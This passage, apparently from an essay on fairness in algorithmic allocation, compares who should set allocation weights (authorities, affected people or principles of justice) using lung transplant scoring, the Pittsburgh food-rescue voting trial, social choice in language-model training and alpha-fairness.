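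Alcorn calculated the overall result in two ways. The first pooled everyone's answers, which gave the most weight to hospital professionals, the largest group. The second gave six groups equal weight. Laboratory professionals were only 4% of the total, so each of them counted about 11 times as much as each hospital professional. Alcorn used the second result to compare the community's priorities with those of the OPTN's Lung Committee.

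The sharpest disagreement was over whether to favour the sickest candidates or those likely to live longest after a transplant. The old score favoured the sickest by 67 to 33. The committee's answers favoured them by about 75 to 25, while the general public's favoured those likely to live longest by 64 to 36. The weights adopted in 2023 were equal. One person at the meeting suspected that participants had been thinking of long-term survival, although the exercise asked about the first year. The score now uses expected survival over five years.

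| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Weight since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having been a living donor | 5% | 4.7% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports good early results, with more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The OPTN had already begun extending the approach to kidneys in 2022, with a public weighting exercise that drew 431 participants. The MIT team also worked on the pancreas, heart and liver. By December 2025, lungs had a national points policy of this kind but the heart version was still to come, according to *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*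 (2025).

In November 2025 the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on closeness to 15%. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, explains the reasons in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. It had found that more lungs were going to patients out of sequence, and that the rise correlated with the introduction of the score. HRSA expects shorter distances to simplify logistics and improve compliance, but says the change will not completely solve the problem.

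The change is larger than it looks. Because every other weight fell in proportion, closeness now counts 59% more relative to everything else. Suppose one candidate leads by 10 points on the other attributes, while a rival lives near the donor hospital and leads by 0.8 on a distance rating that runs from 0 to 1. Under the 2023 weights the first candidate wins, by 10 points to 8. Under the new ones that lead shrinks to 9.4 points and the rival's grows to 12. (The example keeps the distance scale constant, but the board replaced that as well.)

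The OPTN's own Lung Committee unanimously opposed the change. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cites modelling that predicts more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among candidates who are hard to match. It also argues that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself. The simulations of Papalexopoulos and colleagues also suggest that deaths would rise, but they used patient data from 2009 to 2011. The board acted through an emergency procedure, and the change took effect in May 2026. HRSA confirms that the new weights apply while the formal policy process, including public comment, continues.

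The board's defenders can say that it carries the responsibility and that a ranking is worth little if people ignore it. That is a fair reason to consider a factor the original analysis omitted. But two of the main arguments for leaving weights to an authority are its technical knowledge and its fair procedure, and both are weaker here because the specialists disagreed with the board and patients could comment formally only after the decision.

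### Boston's school timetable

One school bus can serve several schools only if they start at different hours, so some children have to start early or finish late. In 2017 Boston's public schools turned to MIT researchers for an algorithm to set start times for the whole district. The researchers included Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on the lung score.

The district's officials set the objectives, which were later starts to help teenagers sleep, earlier finishes for young children, and low transport costs. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind it, the first reform of start times in 30 years.

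Most schools would have had to change their hours, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15. Parents who had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours protested at meetings and in petitions. The superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

The authority's objectives were defensible, and the plan was a large improvement by those measures. But they covered only the finished timetable and gave no weight to the disruption of switching to it, which was the main burden for many families. The outcome partly supports the case for accountability, since parents knew whom to blame and got a quick response. It also left the old timetable in place, including its early starts for teenagers. The families who gained from the reversal did not necessarily have the strongest claim, because a protest reflects how many people object and how easily they can organise.

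### Interested authorities and hidden weights

The body that sets the weights may have a stake in the result. An investor-owned US utility earns a regulated return on what it builds, so a large new customer that justifies new lines and power stations can raise its profits. If that utility also decides how to weigh a data centre's needs against a village's, the village has reason to worry even if the engineers are honest. A regulator is supposed to correct for this, but regulators face pressure too. The governor of Texas appoints the state's utility commissioners and has pressed them for tighter control of data centres. The commission may have softened its connection rules because it listened to good objections or because it gave way to a powerful industry.

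Transplant hospitals have a similar conflict. Under US heart allocation rules, a patient's priority depends partly on which devices keep the patient alive, so a hospital can raise it by choosing a more intensive treatment. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that designers should plan for such strategic behaviour. A weight chosen using past data may have a different effect once hospitals adapt to it.

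Even a well-meaning authority can set weights without noticing. UNOS, the contractor that ran the transplant network when the lung score was designed, wanted to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones, but a rating scale mixes the two. Suppose closeness has 15% of the weight in a 100-point score. If the rating falls steadily from 1 at the donor hospital to 0 at 1,000 nautical miles, a candidate loses 1.5 points for every 100 miles. If it reaches 0 at 500 miles, the candidate loses 3. The published weight is 15% in both cases, so only someone who reads the technical annex would know that distance matters twice as much to nearby candidates under the second scale.

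In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared the ethical priorities of US organ allocation with the statistical design of its predictive risk scores, and found that the scores emphasise model performance. Accurate prediction is desirable, but a committee that asks only for accuracy has not decided which patient characteristics are fair to use.

Supporters of this view have three main replies. The simplest is that publishing the weights lets people challenge specific numbers. On HRSA's comment page, one anonymous writer argued that waiting-list survival should stay at 25 points and that living donors deserved more than 4.7, an argument nobody could have made about the old circles. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* goes further and finds a duty of transparency in European human rights law, although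 states keep discretion over how to balance equality and overall benefit.

The EU AI Act, however, leaves a gap for electricity. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk AI systems. The assessment must cover the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. But Article 27 exempts the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Allocation software that is not a safety component would fall outside that category, but it would probably not count as high-risk at all, so the grid company would be unlikely to owe an assessment either way. For systems that Article 27 does cover, the duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026,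 but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027.

The second reply is that groups can appeal, and FERC's rejection of most of PJM's plan shows that outside review can stop an operator. But FERC acted on legal grounds, and a lawful rule can still give the district too little. Appeals also take money and expertise, which a data centre's owner can supply more easily than a rural district can. Public consumer advocates reduce that imbalance but do not remove it.

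Elections can influence the weights. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, one of the states that elect their utility commissioners, replaced two of them by wide margins after a campaign about rising power bills. According to Harder, candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms called for stronger protection against higher bills. Electoral pressure works best for large groups with a shared complaint, such as households that pay for electricity. Patients waiting for lungs are too few to swing an election, and some will die before the next one. They depend much more on the expert committees and advance consultation that the OPTN's board overrode or skipped in November 2025.

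## The view that the people affected should set the weights

An expert committee can represent patients on a waiting list, but another way to represent them is to ask them and use their answers to set the weights. On this view, the grid company would still run the software and order the cuts, but it would set the weights by combining the judgements of the residents and the data centre's operators, using a rule that everyone knew in advance.

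One argument for this view is that people know things about their own lives that nobody has written down. Residents know which house has an oxygen concentrator and whose well pump stops in an outage, but a network model records only the load at an electrical bus. In Boston, parents knew what a 7:15 school start would do to a household with two jobs.

Participation may also be right whether or not it improves the result. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the instrumental reason for involving people, that it leads to better outcomes, from the normative reason, that those who live with a system should help shape it. If the normative reason is sound, a regulator who guessed the residents' weights exactly would still have wronged them by not asking.

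General principles also leave a lot for an engineer to fill in. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, point out that people who fully agree on principles still disagree about the objectives, thresholds and trade-offs that software needs. In earlier research they cite, some groups thought it fairest to assign tasks at random. Others wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences to a similar degree, and some also wanted everyone to work for about the same amount of time.

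### Counting and deliberating

People who hold this view disagree about how to consult those affected. Some favor counting, which takes people's preferences as they stand and combines them by a fixed rule, as an election does. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Others favor deliberation, in which people hear each other's reasons before they decide and can change their minds or the options.

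Suppose the grid company asks the district and the data centre to rank the four divisions of the 100 megawatts. Their rankings are exact opposites, so a count that treats the two groups equally ends in a four-way tie. In a discussion, the residents might say they most fear losing power between five and nine in the evening, and the data centre's engineers might answer that they can run on generators for four hours. A plan in which the data centre uses its generators during those hours could then suit both groups better than any of the four divisions. Counting the original rankings could not have produced this plan, because it was not one of the options.

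Discussion has weaknesses too, since confident speakers can dominate it and it may never reach a decision. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) draws on political theorists who think that discussion and voting need each other. A vote ends the discussion, gives everyone equal status and records who dissented.

### The Pittsburgh food trial

Lee and colleagues ran an early full trial of the counting approach over about a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food about to expire, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Employees called dispatchers choose who receives each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100. When the trial began, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues attributed this to convenience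 and to dispatchers' tendency to remember the places they had used recently.

The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips tend to favour wealthier recipients. Longer trips reach poorer recipients but take more of the volunteers' time.

The researchers recruited 23 participants. They included all the staff who oversee matching, and the rest answered an email to the charity's contact list. The people who eat the food took no part. Each participant built a model of their own judgement in up to three steps:

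1. In the first session, they answered 40 to 50 questions that each showed two possible recipients and asked which should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Software then fitted a weight for each factor.
2. Those who wanted to could write an explicit rule, with so many points for a high poverty rate and so many for a short drive. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.
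3. Fifteen participants compared the two models on 50 fresh questions and chose the one that better represented them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written.

The fitted model works much like the preference model in SEED-SET, except that the answers come from a person and the score is a weighted sum of the recipient's factors. Suppose someone's weights are 2 for poverty and −1.5 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant shelter rated 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time gets a score of 0.7, and a nearby pantry rated 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.3. The model predicts that this person would choose the shelter about 66% of the time.

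A person's weights can depend on how researchers ask for them, and two participants had good reasons for preferring different methods. One employee favoured income and poverty when she wrote a rule, but travel time when she compared particular recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons. A participant from a recipient organisation kept his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his new answers and his fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices.

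### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With *m* options, the rule gives an option *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins.

All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, so the researchers asked how much influence each group should have and weighted its votes by the average answer.

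| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Votes per person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put the donors last or tied for last, since their involvement ends once the food leaves the building.

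A made-up donation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose everyone within a group agrees, and three places could take the food:

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | Church | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School | Church |
| Volunteers | 19 | School | Shelter | Church |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Church | School |

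The school wins under the Borda rule with 108 points, against 103 for the church and 89 for the shelter. If only first choices counted, the church would win with 46 votes. If the four groups had equal votes, the shelter would win under the Borda rule. The groups' opinions are the same in all three cases.

The participants set the weights, but the researchers had already chosen the method. The researchers averaged the participants' views on voting shares, which gave each person's view the same influence, although nearly all the participants thought that groups should have unequal influence over donations. The researchers also chose the Borda rule, described it to participants in neutral language and asked for their reactions. Most approved, but three found it hard to think of any alternative, and one of those three accepted the rule because he knew of no other way.

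### What the trial found

Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' real decisions and with a random choice among recipients that were open and could take the food.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
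| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more places and poorer areas without longer trips, so the dispatchers' habits had been wasteful as well as uneven. The drop in inequality is weak evidence for participation because random choice reduced inequality further, to an index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is stronger evidence, since random choice would not produce it. But the test did not include a formula written by the staff alone, so it cannot separate the benefit of asking 23 people from that of applying any consistent formula.

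Participants generally thought the process was fair. One volunteer called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight people felt more sympathy for the charity afterwards, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. Staff learned that they had been using different criteria from each other, and that volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and food access, trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave these factors little weight, though she still called the algorithm fair.

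These are the views of a few people who chose to take part and met the researchers repeatedly. One donor said he thought the system was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. All but one of the participants were white, and of the 16 who answered a survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Eight left before the stage where they would have compared their models, including four of the six donors. The test used their models anyway, so most of the donors' votes came from models the donors had never reviewed.

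The trial also provides little evidence about serious conflict. Distance was among the top three factors in every group's average model, and every model favoured needier recipients. The groups differed mainly over how to balance the factors. Lee and colleagues would like to know what happens when opinions are polarised, and suggest that voting might then need public deliberation alongside it. They also consider it virtually impossible to gain by giving false answers, because a model affects many unpredictable decisions. That is plausible with 380 possible recipients, but much less so with two claimants on one grid, where the data centre's operator knows that every shortage will put it in competition with the district.

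### What the charity used afterwards

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use. 412 Food Rescue later adopted a tool called Suggested Nonprofits from Food Rescue Hero, the nonprofit platform the charity uses to run its deliveries. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to a research partnership with Min Kyung Lee, who led the Pittsburgh trial, and Jonathan Lynn. The tool screens out places that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves the rest up the list if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. The account does not mention individual models or votes. The tool does not use local data on food insecurity, because coverage is uneven across the cities that use the platform, so it omits much of the information about need that the Pittsburgh participants weighed.

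The tool became widely available in 2024, and Food Rescue Hero soon reported more donations to organisations that had been getting few. Ridge writes in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries have since doubled at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, since sites that have an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. Still, the charity seems to have reached much of its original goal with a simple ranking.

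Other food charities have also automated without a vote. The system in *Automating Food Drop* (2024) finds food banks for rejected truckloads of food. It went into use in April 2024 with an algorithm that the researchers chose based on their own theory and experiments. The trial has mainly influenced research. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a Harvard lecture by one of the trial's authors, still uses it as the working example of "virtual democracy", in which learned models of people vote in their place.

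### Social choice and language models

Companies that train language models face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, software fits a score to the comparisons, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score well. If the people disagree, the score has to favour some of them over others.

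Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should deliberately choose who gives feedback, in what form, and which rule combines it. Where asking everyone affected is impractical, they suggest a representative sample, elected representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. They expect such methods to be fairer, to catch more factual errors and to win wider acceptance.

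The choice of rule is not a formality. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first. Each option wins under one of the rules, and voting theorems show that no rule avoids every difficulty of this kind.

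Later work has shown that developers were already using a voting rule without having chosen one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof. If there are unlimited comparisons and the score can take any value for each answer, the standard fitting method ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would. So a developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score has adopted something close to the rule from Pittsburgh. It ranks answers that most people find acceptable above those that some love and others hate. Critics say this favours blandness. Some developers first reduce each set of comparisons to its majority verdict. This amounts to using Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

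Under the Borda rule, adding a near-duplicate of an option can change the winner, and this weakness matters for allocation too. Suppose the 23-voter example also had an option B₂, almost identical to B, and every voter placed it directly below B. B would now win with 47 points to C's 35, although nobody had changed their mind about A, B or C. Language models often produce near-duplicates because they can phrase one answer in many ways. In Pittsburgh, an organisation that registered two similar sites could have gained in the same way.

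Halpern and colleagues describe several responses. One requires that adding a near-copy of an answer leave the scores of unrelated answers almost unchanged. Another skips the single score and trains the language model directly on the pairwise preferences. In generative social choice, a language model drafts the options instead of starting from a fixed list. It writes a statement meant to satisfy a given set of participants and estimates from their survey answers how much each person would like it. The method's formal guarantees assume that the model performs both tasks perfectly, so experiments are needed to show how well it works in practice.

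### Software for deliberation

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, also drafts statements, but people respond to the drafts. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that democratic authority rests on inclusive, reasoned public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the draft to show the group. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

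The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. Views within groups tended to converge. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest lead, although a machine that only matched human mediators could still serve far more groups. A more basic criticism is that the participants wrote to the machine and not to each other. They read a summary of the group's views but never had to answer each other's objections, and doing so is supposed to be a large part of deliberation. Participants may also agree on a statement without agreeing on the weights. The residents and the data centre's operator could endorse "essential needs should come first"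 and still disagree about whether the district should get 10 megawatts or 40.

Through Komitee Equal Shares, residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, express their priorities in numbers. Since 2021, a foundation there has invited about 40 residents each year, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 francs to local cultural projects. In 2025, 38 residents considered 121 proposals. They first agreed on eight "impact fields", such as inclusion or support for newcomers, and decided online how much each should count. They then assessed the proposals in groups, one for each field, and finally voted individually by distributing points.

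The software builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which splits the budget equally among voters as virtual money. A project is funded only if its supporters can pay for it together. At each step, the method funds the project that costs its supporters least for the benefit they get, and deducts what they paid. For example, four voters might have 400 francs to spend on projects that cost 100 each. Three of them like the same four concerts, and the fourth wants a puppet theatre. Funding the projects with the most votes would pay for all four concerts. Under equal shares, the three concertgoers have 300 francs, enough for three concerts, and the fourth voter's 100 francs pay for the puppet theatre.

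Yang and Scheurer also give the impact fields virtual money, in proportion to the weights the residents set. If inclusion has twice the weight of creativity, it gets twice as much money. Each funded project comes with a receipt that lists how much came from individual voters and how much from each field. The 2025 committee funded 43 projects with 378,901 francs.

The residents fixed the weights before they voted, which makes it harder to adjust a weight so that a favourite project wins. But people may choose differently in the abstract, as the Pittsburgh employee did when she wrote her rule. Winterthur was also an easier case than a power shortage, because the residents were mostly judging other people's proposals for spending a foundation's money, and nobody lost electricity if a project was rejected.

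### Choosing from someone else's list

A vote can only decide between the options offered. Robertson and Salehi (2020) examined San Francisco's school assignment system in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. Families ranked as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm satisfied their rankings as far as places allowed. By 2018 the district's board had voted to redesign the system, partly because families' preferences were segregated by race and income. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

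The rankings also left out what some families wanted most. The African American Parent Advisory Council asked for high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school, but families could only rank schools that already existed. A family without a car might also rank a nearby school first because no bus went to the better one, and the algorithm would treat this as a preference.

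Robertson and Salehi still accept that collecting and combining preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power, citing the Pittsburgh work. Their remedies include letting families weigh features of schools and influence the system's settings, and holding public deliberation about both. The Pittsburgh trial gave the people involved some of this influence, since its eight factors came from earlier interviews with them. But the researchers kept only factors that came up often and had reliable data. Participants could give distance less weight but could not vote for more drivers.

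The same problem would arise on the grid, where residents could set every weight in the software and still have no way to ask for a second power line. Deliberation can add options to the list, as happened with the generator plan, but only if the company has to consider them.

### Consultation without power

An operator can also invite people to take part and then ignore them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation appears to involve people but uses this to reach a goal it had already chosen. They quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who argued that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefit.

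Evidence from research projects supports the worry that participants get little control over the AI itself. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 projects that described their approach to AI as participatory. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, such as the factors it used or the objective it pursued. In 74 projects the leaders decided who took part, and in none could participants rule out using AI (though a project that dropped the AI would not have been in the sample). These are published research projects, so commercial practice may be better or worse.

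Defenders can reply that explicit weights make token participation easier to detect. A recipient organisation in Pittsburgh could see that its group had 24% of the vote, and a resident of Winterthur can read on a receipt what their points went towards. After an ordinary consultation, nobody can tell whether a comment changed anything. But visible weights do not bind anyone, as the later change to the lung score showed. In Pittsburgh, dispatchers would always have made the final decision, as nearly all the participants wanted. To give people real control, a grid company would have to commit beforehand to using the weights they chose, within stated limits, and a regulator would have to enforce that commitment.

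### The cost in time

Good participation takes time. The Pittsburgh participants gave four or five sessions of an hour or more each, for $10 an hour, and about a third of them dropped out. The lung survey took eight minutes, and it is doubtful that anyone can work out much about life and death in that time. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that they had scaled back their plans because of deadlines and budgets. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

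Choosing participants by lot reduces the burden of taking part, because a few dozen people can do the work for a whole town, and the organiser can pay them and arrange childcare. Models of people's judgement reduce it further. Nobody could vote on a hundred donations a day, but a model built with a few hours of a person's help can vote on their behalf.

However, the model records what that person thought when they trained it, and Delgado and colleagues warn that such models become outdated. One researcher who had built an allocation system told them that many participants' priorities had changed a great deal by the end of the exercise. Some began by thinking about their own access to the resource, then wondered as they compared cases whether they should care about poverty elsewhere. Deliberation is meant to produce this kind of learning, but it makes participants' earlier answers a poor guide.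 The grid company could invite residents to retrain their models every year, or after any shortage that went badly. Each round would take up more of their evenings, and those who returned would increasingly be people with time to spare.

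## The view that principles of justice should decide, whatever the groups prefer

Even a well-attended vote can produce an unjust result. Suppose the grid company's network also serves 50 households at the end of one long line, and cutting them off first is the cheapest way to handle every shortage. The other 9,950 households would pay slightly less if the company always did this, and they might vote for it after a long and courteous discussion. On the third view, the vote would not make the policy fair, because what the company owes the 50 households does not depend on how many other people agree.

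The 50 households have 0.5% of the votes. A defender of this view would say that they deserve more than 0.5% of the consideration, since they already have the worst service and another evening without power would hurt them more than it would hurt a household that rarely has an outage. People who have had poor service for years often stop expecting better, so these households may ask for little, and a system that only adds up requests would then neglect them further.

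The same reasoning applies to a plan that a regulator has lawfully approved.

### Four principles of distribution

Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. In practice they often favour the worse off, because the first megawatt a group receives usually does more good than the hundredth. But if the data centre gets more benefit from each megawatt than the district does, a utilitarian will give it more power even when the district has very little. The American philosopher John Rawls objected that this reasoning treats one person's gain as if it could make up for another's loss.

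The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the priority view in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* He held that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, where being worse off is judged in absolute terms, not by comparison with others. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Anyone who values equality in itself has to say that cutting the data centre's power without helping the district would be an improvement in one respect, a problem the priority view therefore avoids.

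Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If one plan gives two groups benefits of 5 each and another gives them 6 and 20, the principle favours the second, because the worse-off group gets more. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and ranked it below equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. In 1974 he wrote that it was not meant for small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat patients. An engineer who maximises the worst-served customer's electricity supply on one afternoon uses the same calculation, but cannot claim Rawls's support for it. National rules on who gets electricity come closer to what he had in mind.

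A guaranteed minimum sets a floor that nobody may fall below. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, but not, in itself, whether some have more than others. Above the floor, an operator could maximise the total or hold a vote.

### From total benefit to the worst-off party

The first three principles fit on one scale, called alpha-fairness, which engineers developed for sharing capacity on communication networks. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use a version for groups of recipients. If *u*ᵢ is the benefit to party *i*, the software looks for the allocation with the highest value of:

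W(α) = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), when α is 0 or more but not 1

W(1) = Σ ln *u*ᵢ

The number α sets how quickly further benefits lose weight as a party becomes better off. If one party has half as much as another, a small gain to the poorer party counts the same as an equal gain to the richer one when α = 0, twice as much when α = 1, and four times as much when α = 2.

Suppose the grid company has three plans, and a unit of benefit means the same for both groups. The table gives each plan's score, and the plan with the highest score in a row wins. Scores can't be compared across rows.

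| Value of α | Residents 2, data centre 12 | Residents 4, data centre 8 | Residents 5, data centre 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total benefit) | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.0419 | −0.0059 | −0.0053 |
| No upper limit (benefit of the worse-off party) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The first plan ranks highest when α is below about 0.57, the second when α is between about 0.57 and 3.25, and the third when α is higher. A utilitarian would set α at 0. As α grows without limit, only the worse-off party's benefit matters, as under the difference principle. Any value in between gives the worse off some priority, and Parfit's view does not specify how much.

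The level of a floor has a similar effect, although a floor is not a point on this scale. If the company maximises total benefit among the plans that give the residents at least 4, it chooses the second plan. A floor of 5 leaves only the third, and a floor of 2 excludes none, so the company chooses the first.

Picking α is a value choice, like picking a division rule, and no measurement of the network can show which α is right. An engineer who picks 1 only because it is a common default is still making a value choice.

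Even an operator who has settled on a principle needs to estimate who benefits and by how much. Wang and Chen point out that a model trained on biased records may underestimate the benefits to a disadvantaged group. Which side this error favours depends on the principle. Suppose software has 90 megawatts to share, and each megawatt does as much good in the district as at the data centre, but the software predicts only half as much good in the district. If it equalises predicted benefits, the district gets 60 megawatts and the data centre 30. If it maximises the predicted total, the data centre gets all 90.

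### Fairness as a planner's judgement

In most fairness software, the operator's goal and the fairness rule are both about predictions, such as how often a lender correctly approves good borrowers from each group. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, instead give the decision-maker a measure of its own gain, such as profit, and give each group subject to the decisions a measure of how much its members benefit. A third party, the social planner, looks only at how the groups' benefits are spread. An egalitarian planner adds up the gaps between groups, while a Rawlsian planner looks at the benefit of the worst-off group.

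This fits the third view well, because the planner judges what the groups receive and does not count their votes. The choice of theory can also matter a great deal. Gupta and colleagues tried both planners on a German dataset of loan applicants, with a separate approval threshold for each group. Under the Rawlsian measure, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum gain, but removing all inequality between the groups left it with less than 75%.

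The planner is a formula, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave the choice of theory open. They want the stakeholders to choose a policy together after seeing the trade-offs. That is more honest than fixing a fairness rule without knowing those trade-offs, but it is also risky, because a lender who sees those two figures before choosing has an obvious incentive to favor Rawls's theory out of self-interest.

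### Principles instead of preferences

Philosophers make a related case in the debate over AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems suitable goals or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the premise that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what people choose or believe, since people can be mistaken. A system that maximises the satisfaction of preferences also does not account for how that satisfaction is distributed.

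Gabriel also rejects building the correct moral theory into the system. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality. Even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, because people hold a variety of reasonable beliefs about value. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite disagreeing about morality.

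However, people can accept the same principle and mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially on what these meant and how to apply them. The largest share of the documents came from private industry.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, argue from what a system's operator owes to everyone the system affects. They criticise two popular targets for alignment, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They say both targets give too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify its actions to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about value. They conclude that the right targets are principles that come out of a fair process.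 By this standard, software that followed the grid company's intentions perfectly would still be misaligned if the company could not justify the cuts to the district.

A fair process must also deal with claims of different strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The data centre asked for three times as many megawatts as the district, but that does not make its claim three times as strong. When a good can't be divided, Broome allowed for lotteries that give stronger claims better odds. If two hamlets need the only free repair crew and one has a claim three times as strong as the other's, that hamlet should have a 75% chance of getting it. Someone would still have to judge how strong each claim is.

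LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, raises a serious objection to relying on fair processes. Even if everyone agrees on a procedure, the software may use a poor measure of what they agreed on, and they may be unable to check what it does. Differences in power, expertise and information also let some people influence the process more than others. The first two problems would affect a regulator's weights or a popular vote equally. The inequality is more damaging to Gabriel and Keeling's principles, which get their authority from the fairness of the process. On the grid, the data centre's owner would have the same advantage over the residents as in a regulatory appeal.

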